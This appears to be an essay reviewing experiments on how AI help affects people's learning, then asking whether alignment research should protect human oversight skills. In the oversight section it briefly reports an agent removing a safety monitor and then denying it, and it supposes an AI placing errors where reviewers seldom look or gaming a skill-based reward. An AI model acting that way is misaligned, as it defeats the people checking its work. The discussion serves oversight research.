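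The most useful experiments give people different kinds of AI help at random, then take the AI away and test them.

### Hints or answers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) tested two kinds of AI help on nearly 1,000 high-school students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial ran in about fifty classes at a school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some students practised with a chatbot that worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used a tutor based on the same model, GPT-4, that gave hints from teachers instead of solutions. A third group had no AI. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

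The chatbot raised practice grades by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%. On the exam, students who practised with the chatbot scored 17% lower than students who never had AI. The tutor group scored about the same as the students without AI, as KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports.

Practice grades were a very poor guide to learning. The tutor group got 127% more practice problems right than the students without AI, who therefore got at most 44% right. Those students got most of their practice problems wrong but did as well on the exam as the students with the tutor.

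The tutor prevented a loss but did not produce a gain, a distinction that *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) stresses. Unlike the chatbot, the tutor withheld answers, and it worked from teachers' hints, which probably made its help more accurate. The trial can't show which difference mattered more. Other guided tutors have produced gains. In an experiment by Kestin's team, undergraduates learned more physics from a carefully designed AI tutor than in an active-learning class, although the researchers measured only the immediate gain.

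### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once, by writing two short programs. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference of about 15 percentage points. The paper reports it as 17%, and Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% and 67%. The effect is large either way, at 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group did not finish significantly sooner.

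The participants knew how to program but were new to the library. More than half had been programming for at least seven years, and the group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. Evidently, experts can also suffer never-skilling when they have to learn something new.

The researchers watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted 24 of the AI users into six styles.

| How they used the AI | People | Quiz score | Time taken |
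| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

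The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, close to the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. So even the better styles seem to have preserved learning rather than improved it.

The comparison between styles is much weaker than the main result, because participants chose their own style. Someone who was curious about the library would probably ask more questions and also do better on the quiz, with or without AI. The instructions and pay may also have encouraged people to hand the work to the AI. Shen and Tamkin told participants to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee, so they earned nothing extra for learning the library.

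### When seeing the answer helps

*Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite for writing. In its three experiments, people improved badly written cover letters. Everyone first had a short lesson on five principles of clear writing. In the first experiment, with 2,238 people, some then practised with a tool that instantly rewrote a letter according to those principles, some practised alone, and some did not practise.

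The people who had practised with the tool scored 0.38 standard deviations higher on a new letter without AI than those who had practised alone. That would put an average member of the AI group ahead of about 65% of the other group. The advantage was just as large a day later, although the AI group had typed much less and reported less effort. The people who had practised alone did no better the next day than those who had not practised.

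A later experiment with 2,003 people tested why. One group could look at a letter that the AI had improved but could not edit it. They learned as much as the people who practised with the tool and took over two minutes less, so the learning seems to have come from seeing a good example.

But these gains were probably smaller than the scores suggest, because GPT-4o graded the letters on the same five principles that the tool applied. When people compared letters from the first experiment and chose which applicant to interview, they picked those from the AI group 54% of the time and those who had practised alone 50% of the time. The experiments also covered only one short task, over at most one day. Lira and colleagues doubt that the result would carry over to mathematics or programming, where a correct answer often doesn't show how to reach it.

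Open chatbots have also helped with a broader task. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an immediate test without it, and 3.9 points higher a week later. The first test had only five questions, so the initial gain was about a third of a question. The essays they wrote without AI a week later were also 0.24 standard deviations better.

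Most of these students used the chatbot to explain things. Only 9% of the AI users mainly had it do the work, which is about seven people if half of the students were allowed AI. Those students handed in better essays on the day but had no advantage a week later. The Turkish students, by contrast, tended to rely on the chatbot to do the work for them. The two trials differed in age group, subject and incentives, so we can't tell why their students behaved so differently. Both habits are common in survey results cited by *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026), where 54% of college students in science and engineering used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers.

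Using AI early helped law students in a University of Minnesota trial. According to Midwest Frontier AI, about 100 students worked through four linked tasks, some with AI from the start and others only for the final edit. Those who had used it to summarise the law did better on a later task that everyone did without AI. They may have learned more from a better summary, but the later task covered the same law, so the trial doesn't show that they had become better at legal reasoning in general.

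### Professionals without their tool

*Generative AI at work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied customer-support agents whose employer gave an AI assistant to different agents at different times. The assistant suggested replies and raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by about 15%, with the largest gains among the least skilled.

Outages served as unplanned tests of how agents worked without the assistant. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarises evidence that agents who had used the assistant still handled chats faster during outages than they had before they got it. This suggests that they had learned something from its recommendations, which drew on the work of the most productive agents. However, agents also get faster with ordinary experience, and faster chats are not necessarily better. Similar problems also recur in this work, so remembering a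 good reply may be enough to handle them.

The study most relevant to experts is a randomised trial of 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms, led by the economist David Autor. Some had an AI drafting assistant for three months. Attorneys who didn't know who had the assistant then scored the lawyers' work. *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that drafts made with AI were 0.34 standard deviations better after 10 days and 0.38 better after 90.

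At the end, all the lawyers reviewed and corrected a patent draft without AI. Those who had used AI for three months did 0.32 standard deviations better, according to The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026). Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* adds that the gain came from senior lawyers. Juniors showed no average gain, and more of them scored either very well or very badly.

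This is the best evidence so far that practising professionals can improve by using AI at work. The difference between seniors and juniors is much less certain. Only 24 juniors took the final test, 7 of them in the group without AI, according to the Korean summary *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026). With groups of 17 and 7, the difference in averages has a standard error of about 0.45 standard deviations. The seniors' gain was the same size, so the trial could easily have missed an equal gain among juniors. Nearly a third of the lawyers did not complete the trial, and Google paid for it and supplied the tool.

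### Trying first and getting good feedback

These trials are relevant to seven conditions that might determine whether using AI builds skill. Support for a condition is experimental if researchers varied the condition on purpose, comparative if the support comes from differences between existing cases, and conjectural if the condition is only a plausible explanation.

People who try a problem before seeing the answer find out what they don't know. Lira and colleagues cite earlier work in which people learned more by trying first and using AI afterwards than in the reverse order. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, and their quiz advantage was largest on debugging questions. The Hechinger Report describes students whose brain activity rose when they got ChatGPT after writing an essay by themselves, though brain activity doesn't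 measure writing skill.

People who were shown a finished cover letter learned from it without first trying to improve that letter themselves, so the experimental evidence for trying first is mixed. Trying first probably matters most when the answer doesn't show how it was reached. A reader can see the principles behind a good cover letter in the letter itself, whereas the solution to an equation may be a single number. Go professionals also improved most in the opening, where they could learn a lot just by looking at an engine's moves.

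Good feedback has also helped in experiments. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes a trial with 274 people in which mathematics help written by ChatGPT produced learning gains of 17%, against 1.85% with no help. In the remaining experiment by Lira and colleagues, with 2,997 people, those who practiced with AI scored 0.20 standard deviations higher on the later test than those who received feedback from professional editors. All the groups revised their letters the day after writing them, so the AI's advantage probably came from the quality of its examples rather than its speed. The advantage disappeared when people judged whom to interview.

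Accurate help can also make people stop trying. Yao describes a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI tool deferred to it and stopped improving. Inaccurate help can still be useful, as it was with early chess computers. The trials show that help can be better than no help, but none of them varied only its speed or only its accuracy, so the importance of either feature is conjecture.

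### Practice, performance and tests without AI

Go and chess players study with AI but perform without it, whereas doctors use AI on the job. The evidence that this separation matters comes only from comparing such groups, and other groups don't fit the pattern. The Turkish students also practised with AI and took the exam without it, but the chatbot group still learned less. The patent lawyers and support agents used AI in their daily work and seem to have gained from it.

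Separating study with AI from live work may therefore help mainly by ensuring that people sometimes work without it. It can't ensure that they think while studying. A hospital could test whether separation helps by letting some doctors use the AI only to review recordings of their own examinations and others only during live examinations, then comparing how well both groups perform without it.

Tests without AI could also matter because they give people a reason to learn. In a simple model by Contractor and Reyes, if AI can write the essay, a student's own work no longer improves her grade, so she works less and learns less. In their experiment, students earned more for doing well, including on the tests without AI, whereas Shen and Tamkin's programmers got the same fee whatever they learned. This may help explain why the results differ, but the trials differed in many other ways.

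People may also need such tests because they misjudge what they have learned. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students in the Turkish trial, including the high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning. Autor warns young professionals of an "illusion of competence" in Lichtenberg (2026), *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*. But people who practised cover letters with AI did not overrate themselves compared with the other groups.

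Competitive programming offers some evidence from real careers. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice and contest site where people can easily use AI, from 2018 to 2025. He could not see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems on the first attempt. Among ordinary users, a one-standard-deviation increase in these signs was associated with gaining about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT came out, roughly 6% of the average gain. The difference was smaller and not statistically significant among users who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Among recent entrants to one of those contests, a larger increase in these signs was associated with higher team scores (p = 0.055).

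The bans may not have caused this. Yao attributes it to qualifying rounds, which select people who use AI well and exclude those who let it replace practice. Good programmers also solve problems on the first attempt even without AI, and they may have less room to improve. The evidence for testing and rewarding unaided skill comes from comparisons, and the Turkish trial shows that a final exam is not enough. Regular tests might work better because a player who loses this month can change how he trains for the next.

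### Expertise, readable answers and responsibility

An expert may understand an AI's suggestion where a beginner can only copy it. The patent trial provides experimental evidence for this, but it included too few juniors to be conclusive. There is also comparative evidence, since the strongest Go professionals adopted engine patterns most fully and the mathematicians who simplified AI proofs already knew the relevant theory.

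Experts do not always learn more from AI than beginners do. Early chess computers helped weaker players more, and Lira and colleagues found that people gained about equally regardless of their initial writing skill. Experienced programmers, like beginners, learned less about Trio with AI. Experts can also benefit less while they are using AI. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field trial in customer service at Alibaba, the assistant raised customers' ratings most for the agents whose ratings were initially lowest and reduced them for those whose ratings were initially highest. That trial did not test anyone without AI. Learning may depend on how far the lesson is above the learner's level, rather than on expertise in general.

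People probably also learn more from AI output they can interpret. The timing of the improvement in Go is comparative evidence for this, but players got more from engines than readable output, so other benefits may explain some of the improvement. The study in which grandmasters learned from AlphaZero had no control group. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, 21 of the 25 AI users whose recordings were available asked for at least one explanation, yet the AI group still learned less on average than the group without AI.

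A chatbot's answer is much easier to read than an engine's list of moves, yet the chatbot harmed the Turkish students' learning. So a verbal explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for people to learn from AI output. The claim that better explanations build experts' unaided skill is still conjecture.

Continued responsibility is the least tested condition. Yao draws a parallel with Beane's (2019) study of robotic surgery. The expert surgeon controlled the robot from a console, so trainees had less to do and the usual ways of learning surgery stopped working. Some trainees found other ways to practise. The study supports the idea that people need to keep making the decisions, but it is one case and doesn't involve AI.

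Formal responsibility is clearly not enough to preserve skill. The Polish doctors remained responsible for every examination, yet their detection rate without AI fell. A doctor can be accountable for the result while waiting for the software to mark the next growth. The condition would be more useful if it required the person to keep searching and deciding, but then it would be hard to distinguish from trying before consulting the AI.

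### Five cases side by side

The table sets the main cases against the seven conditions. The last column describes the students who practised with the open chatbot.

| Condition | Go | Chess | Science | Colonoscopy | School mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tries before seeing the answer | When reviewing games, but often not in opening study | When reviewing games, but often not in opening study | Varies | Often not, since marks appear during the search | Often not |
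| Fast and accurate feedback | Yes | Yes with modern engines | Yes for formal proofs, rarely in the laboratory | Fast, but only on what the camera shows | Fast, but sometimes wrong |
| Study apart from performance | Yes | Yes | Rarely | No | Yes |
| Unaided skill tested and rewarded | Yes, regularly | Yes, regularly | Rarely | Rarely | One exam after practice |
| Enough expertise | Yes | Varies | Usually | Yes | Little |
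| Output a person can interpret | Partly | Partly | Varies | Shows where to look, not why | Yes |
| Person stays responsible | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Less so in practice |
| Unaided performance | Improved | Improved slightly | Unknown | Fell in Poland, but not clearly elsewhere | Fell |

No row in the table cleanly separates the improvements from the declines. The first comes closest, but the records don't show whether Go or chess players usually chose a move before turning on the engine. The Polish doctors' skills declined despite their expertise, and the students' declined despite separate study, so neither condition is sufficient.

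A combination of conditions could still explain the pattern. Perhaps people need both expertise and separate study. Go professionals have both, while the doctors lack separate study and the students lack expertise. But a combination of regular tests and trying first would fit just as well. Five cases are too few to decide between such explanations, because seven conditions, each present or absent, can occur in 128 combinations. Go and chess are also so alike that they count as little more than one case. The Polish decline may partly reflect a change in patients, which would leave only one firm example of harm in the table.

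*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found that the effect did not differ significantly by subject, length of use or type of task. Either these factors matter little or the studies vary too much in other ways to reveal their effects.

Most of the trials also studied people who were new to the task, and most measured learning over minutes or days. The main exception is the patent trial, which studied practising professionals and tested them after three months. Go professionals had already spent years learning to judge positions when superhuman engines arrived. A beginner who sees the answer too early may never develop that judgment, but a professional can compare the answer with what she already knows. Rules that protect beginners, such as giving only hints, could therefore be unnecessary for experts, or even slow them down.

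## Should alignment research aim at these conditions?

Alignment researchers should probably aim at these conditions, but they should first measure whether people keep their ability, and train AI to protect that ability only once the measurements are reliable. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend and value. Part of it concerns oversight, which is people's ability to check, correct and stop an AI system's work. Oversight is the main reason for alignment researchers to care about human skill. The conditions that might build skill, such as trying a problem before seeing the answer, are a poor target in themselves, because none of them cleanly separates the cases where people improved from those where they got worse. Training an AI to impose one of them might irritate users without protecting their skill.

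### Who can tell whether the work is good?

People can't correct an AI's work unless someone can tell that it is wrong, and the AI's own account may not help. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) mentions an OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. A second AI can do much of the checking, but then someone has to decide whether to trust that AI.

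A loss of human skill can cancel out an improvement in the AI. Suppose an AI makes serious errors in 20 of every 1,000 tasks and reviewers catch 80% of those errors, so 4 get through. A later version makes only 10 errors, but the reviewers have come to rely on it and now catch half, so 5 get through. The result would be worse if the AI deliberately put its errors where reviewers seldom look.

People can oversee work they couldn't do themselves. An editor can find a hole in an argument she could not have written. Preserving the ability to check may therefore be easier than preserving every skill that AI replaces. But the two abilities may also decline together. The cancer specialists seem to have become worse both at planning radiation treatment by hand and at checking plans. That evidence is informal, and researchers should test the two abilities separately.

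Some checking hardly depends on human skill. The Lean and Mathlib communities took one day to confirm by computer that the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, was correct, before anyone understood the whole argument. People still had to check that the code proved the right statement, but that is much easier than following the proof. Most work has no such checker. For example, no program can confirm that a medical treatment plan is wise or that a safety experiment tests what it is supposed to test.

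### From lost skill to lost influence

Gradual loss of competence could also reduce people's influence over society. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that incremental AI development could end in an existential catastrophe even without an openly hostile system. Economies and governments have served people partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, that need weakens, and people may find it harder to steer the institutions they depend on.

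Losing skill could speed up people's loss of influence. An official who can't judge an AI's draft budget has little choice but to approve it, and she can't explain to anyone else what is wrong with it. But influence doesn't depend only on skill. Go engines have been stronger than every professional for years, yet people still write the rules, run the tournaments and ban engines from them. A translator can remain excellent and still lose all her influence because clients stop hiring her. If the main danger is that institutions no longer need people, making people more capable will help only where their ability still gives them a say.

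*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume technical progress continues uninterrupted while humans lose power. That assumption is open to question, because falling competence could lead to expensive failures that might prompt companies and governments to slow down or bring back human checks. A hospital could respond to a fall in its doctors' detection rate by scheduling regular days without AI, but it is unlikely to notice the fall if it never switches the AI off.

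Developers have begun to look for a related problem in their own data. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude to see how often the AI might undermine people's own judgement about their beliefs, values or actions. Each of the severe forms occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though the problem seemed to be growing. This is useful evidence about distorted judgement but provides little about skill. A programmer could have a year of accurate, helpful conversations that the study would not flag, and still lose the ability to find bugs without help.

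### What immediate approval rewards

Developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. People give these ratings before anyone knows how well they will later perform without the AI, so the training does not directly reward answers that protect that ability. It may still protect it if people happen to prefer answers that also teach them something.

The trial with Turkish high-school students shows how much the two can differ. Practice grades are only a stand-in for approval, but like approval, they measure how good the help looks at the time. The table scales each measure so that the students who had no AI are at 100.

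| | No AI | Open chatbot | Tutor that gave hints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practice, with AI where available | 100 | 148 | 227 |
| Exam, without AI | 100 | 83 | About 100 |

A developer choosing between the chatbot and no assistant would release the chatbot if they judged it by practice grades and withhold it if they judged it by exam grades. A developer who had built both the chatbot and the tutor would have picked the tutor, the less harmful of the two, on either measure. That was partly luck, because if the tutor had raised practice grades by 30% instead of 127%, students using the chatbot would have done better in practice, even though students using the tutor would still have done better on the exam.

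### Testing people after they use the AI

The most practical first step is to add withdrawal tests to developers' existing evaluations. A developer could randomly assign code reviewers to work for three months with its current assistant, with a version that shows its verdict only after they enter theirs, or with no assistant. Each reviewer would then work without AI to examine programs containing planted flaws.

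The test would have to count false alarms as well as the flaws people found, because a reviewer who flags everything will find every flaw. A second part could have reviewers check AI-written code with and without the AI's explanation of why it is correct. If they found fewer flaws with the explanation, it would be making them worse at oversight, even if they said it helped. Repeating the test some months later would show whether any change had lasted.

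Such a study needs about 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,300 per group. Developers with millions of users could recruit that many people for a study of a general skill, but a narrow field may not have enough specialists willing to take part.

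### Rewarding later ability

A more ambitious step would be to include later ability in the reward that shapes the model during training. A simple version is

*R* = *A* + *λ*(*U* − *U*₀)

Here *A* is the immediate score for the AI's help, *U* is how well the person later does without AI, and *U*₀ is how well the same person would have done if they had never used it. The weight *λ* sets how much later ability counts.

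With the figures from the student trial, the reward is 100 with no AI, 227 with the tutor and 148 − 17*λ* with the chatbot. The chatbot therefore earns a higher reward than having no AI unless *λ* is above about 2.8, which would mean counting a point on the exam nearly three times as much as a point in practice. The mathematics doesn't determine the right value of *λ*, which should be high for a student and close to zero for a tourist who wants a menu translated.

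The second term is very hard to measure. Nobody can observe *U*₀ for someone who used the AI, so developers have to estimate it from a comparison group. The result also comes months later and doesn't show which conversations were responsible. If 300 conversations together change a person's skill by 0.2 standard deviations, the average conversation contributes less than 0.001. Developers could train another model to predict later ability from a single conversation, much as the AlphaZero concept study used a weaker network as a student. But the AI would then learn to produce conversations that the predictor scores highly, whether or not people learned anything from them.

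The reward is also easy to game, even unintentionally, because training reinforces whatever raises the score. The AI could drill people on the kind of question on the test, or drive away weak learners. If five people would score 80 and five would score 40, the average would be 60, but it would rise to 80 if the weaker five gave up before the test. Replacing *U*₀ with each person's score before they started would avoid the need for a comparison group, but the AI would then get credit for everything people learn from ordinary experience.

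Developers could avoid much of this by using withdrawal tests only to compare finished versions of an assistant, not to train it. The model is then under much less pressure to exploit the tests' weaknesses, though developers who keep choosing the highest-scoring version will still exploit them to some extent.

### Models that help people understand them

Alignment researchers could also build models that teach people how the models themselves work. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose doing this through conversation. Interpretability is the study of how AI models arrive at their outputs, and most of its methods inspect a model's internals without the model's cooperation. In *agentic interpretability*, the model builds up a picture of what the user knows and uses it to help the user understand the model better.

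Kim and colleagues hope that people could eventually learn superhuman concepts through conversation with a model, instead of falling further behind as models improve. For example, a reviewer might ask a model why it rejected a piece of code. The model gives a reason suited to her background, then asks her to predict its decision if one line were different. If she guesses wrong, it explains what she misunderstood and tries another example. The closest existing attempt taught four chess grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero, but it used fixed examples and no conversation.

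Researchers can't easily tell whether such a conversation has worked. Kim and colleagues describe the user as "entangled" in the method, because the user's replies help determine what the model explains next. Another user would get a different explanation, so researchers have no fixed text to grade. They could instead ask people afterward to predict the model's decisions in new cases. If people who had talked to the model predicted better than people who had only read a sample of its past decisions, the conversation would have taught them something.

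Kim and colleagues accept that the approach is less suitable for high-stakes situations where a model may be deceptive. An accurate picture of what a reviewer knows also shows what she is likely to miss. The method therefore depends on the model cooperating, which is partly what oversight is meant to check. The method could still train people in ordinary conditions, provided they then tested what they had learned against evidence the model did not control.

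### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies have adopted some version of this aim. The October 2026 update to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, names human agency as one of five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves".

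OpenAI also writes in the Spec that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in the cases they did not anticipate, but that a model that privately decides what someone really wants is "risking paternalism or worse" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). OpenAI says the model should instead raise considerations the user may have overlooked and help her think, without treating its guess about what she would eventually choose as a choice she has made.

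*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, deals with reliance more directly. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse "on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but the answer should be different if she has said that she wants to improve. The constitution also says that people can reasonably depend on doctors and encyclopedias they can't check for themselves, but only if the source is reliable and their trust responds to whether it is.

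Anthropic and OpenAI differ slightly in emphasis. Anthropic's standard requires Claude to estimate what a person would endorse if she thought about it, while OpenAI warns its model against treating such an estimate as her decision. In most cases, both would lead the model to ask her, or to give the answer and offer to explain it.

Neither standard covers a loss that individuals accept but that would seriously harm society. A thousand programmers could each decide, after careful reflection, to let their debugging skills lapse. They might all be right about their own interests and still leave too few people able to check the software everyone uses.

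It is also uncertain how much these documents change models' behavior. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Anthropic admits something similar about Claude. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance in difficult cases. One difficult case would be a junior programmer who has said she wants to learn but has a deadline in an hour. Withdrawal tests would at least show how different versions of the model affect such people.

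### Is this alignment research at all?

One objection is that these conditions are a matter of product design or education policy. The student trial partly supports this. The tutor that avoided the harm ran on the same GPT-4 model as the chatbot that caused it, so the improvement came from its instructions and the teachers' hints and needed no new training method. Schools decide what exams to set and hospitals decide when to switch AI off, and alignment researchers have no special knowledge of either decision.

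The best argument for aiming alignment research at these conditions is that schools and hospitals can't change what a model's training rewards. Developers decide that, and if they reward only immediate approval, every teacher and employer has to work against the result. Helping people keep abilities they value also fits the usual definition of alignment, which covers what people value as well as what they ask for. These reasons justify research on how to measure people's later ability and reward it in training, but they don't justify alignment researchers designing mathematics lessons. Most of the work on particular skills probably belongs to the people who already teach them.

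### People who want the result and not the lesson

Many people use AI to get something done. A shop owner who asks for a spreadsheet formula has no more duty to learn how it works than to learn how her till works. An AI that taught her anyway would waste her time, and she would soon switch to one that didn't.

*Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a broader reason for caution. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A model that withheld answers to keep the population skilled would be choosing on that basis.

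This objection is right about most users, but not everyone needs to keep the skills that oversight depends on, as long as enough people do. A company with 100 programmers may need just ten who can check its most critical code without AI. It can pay those ten to practise, test them regularly and choose an assistant that helps them keep their skills, without imposing unwanted lessons on the other programmers.

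Today's best reviewers learned on ordinary tasks that AI now does, so a company that protects only its current experts may have nobody to replace them with. To train replacements, some juniors would have to do work that an AI could do faster, and employers have an incentive to leave that expense to a competitor. Professional bodies or regulators could require unaided practice, as they already do in some safety-critical jobs. Whether to require it is a policy decision, but alignment researchers could supply tests of whether the requirement works.

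### Would better humans be good enough?

The strongest objection to the oversight argument is that even much better humans may be far too weak to check superhuman systems. Go is a good place to test this objection because professional players have improved and the machines' superiority is easy to measure.

Professionals improved most in the opening, but from 2017 to 2019 they closed on average less than a third of the gap to Leela Zero there, as measured by Leela Zero itself. Shin Jinseo lost one of his three games against KataGo in 2026 even with a two-stone head start. If an engine rates one move a single point above another, a professional usually cannot tell whether it is right. She can check with a different engine, but then she is relying on that engine's evaluation rather than her own judgement.

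Yet people have beaten strong Go engines on equal terms by exploiting a blind spot. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it played ordinary Go so badly that amateurs could beat it.

The adversary's main method is to let KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a closed ring. The adversary then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save, and loses all of it at once. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a bot running KataGo, without a computer's help during play.

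In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences against the flaw. They trained the engine on hand-built positions containing the trap, trained it repeatedly against new adversaries, and replaced its network with one of a different design. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood an adversary newly trained against it. Most of the reliable attacks were new versions of the same loop.

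These results show that people can find and confirm a serious failure in a system without matching its overall ability. An amateur can see that KataGo has just lost a huge group of stones. A system can be superhuman on average and still fail in a way that a careful beginner would not, so strong average performance is a poor reason to stop checking.

The attacks on KataGo are weak evidence that alignment research should aim to make experts better. A program found the flaw by playing as many games as necessary against a fixed copy of KataGo. Professionals had by then studied with similar engines for about five years, but despite their skill they had not brought the flaw to general attention. The person who then exploited it was an amateur. Access to the system and a good automated search seem to matter more than expertise for finding such flaws, although someone still has to recognise what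 the search has found and work out how general it is.

Beating an engine is also different from checking its advice. Pelrine could steer a game into a position where KataGo fails, but that wouldn't tell him whether the move it suggests in an ordinary position is the best one. A Go game ends with a score that shows who won, but if an AI proposes a flawed plan for a safety experiment, there may be no clear result to reveal the mistake. Researchers who have found one flaw would still know little about how many others remain.

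Better experts can probably catch more AI errors while people can still recognise them, and they can make better use of tools that search for failures. But they can't be expected to judge every decision of a system far more capable than they are. If AI soon becomes that capable in most fields, protecting human skill may not help oversight for long.

### Is it worth the effort?

Few people work on alignment, and working on users' skills would leave them less time for research on detecting deception and making models easier to control. If those problems go unsolved, well-trained reviewers may not help much.

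Withdrawal tests are fairly cheap, which partly answers this objection. Comparing two assistants, with 390 people using each, would take about 780 hours of testing if each person took a one-hour test, plus the cost of recruiting people and preparing the tasks. Companies often release new tools to some customers before others, and if they choose the first customers at random, the rest can serve as a comparison group. Researchers could begin with people who check AI systems for a living, such as code reviewers and safety researchers at AI companies, because a loss of skill among them would affect every other kind of alignment work.

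The objection is much stronger against training models to protect people's later ability. That would take years of work on delayed, noisy measurements, and a badly designed reward could make models more irritating without making anyone more capable. Developers wouldn't know which behaviour to reward until a withdrawal test could reliably distinguish between two assistants.
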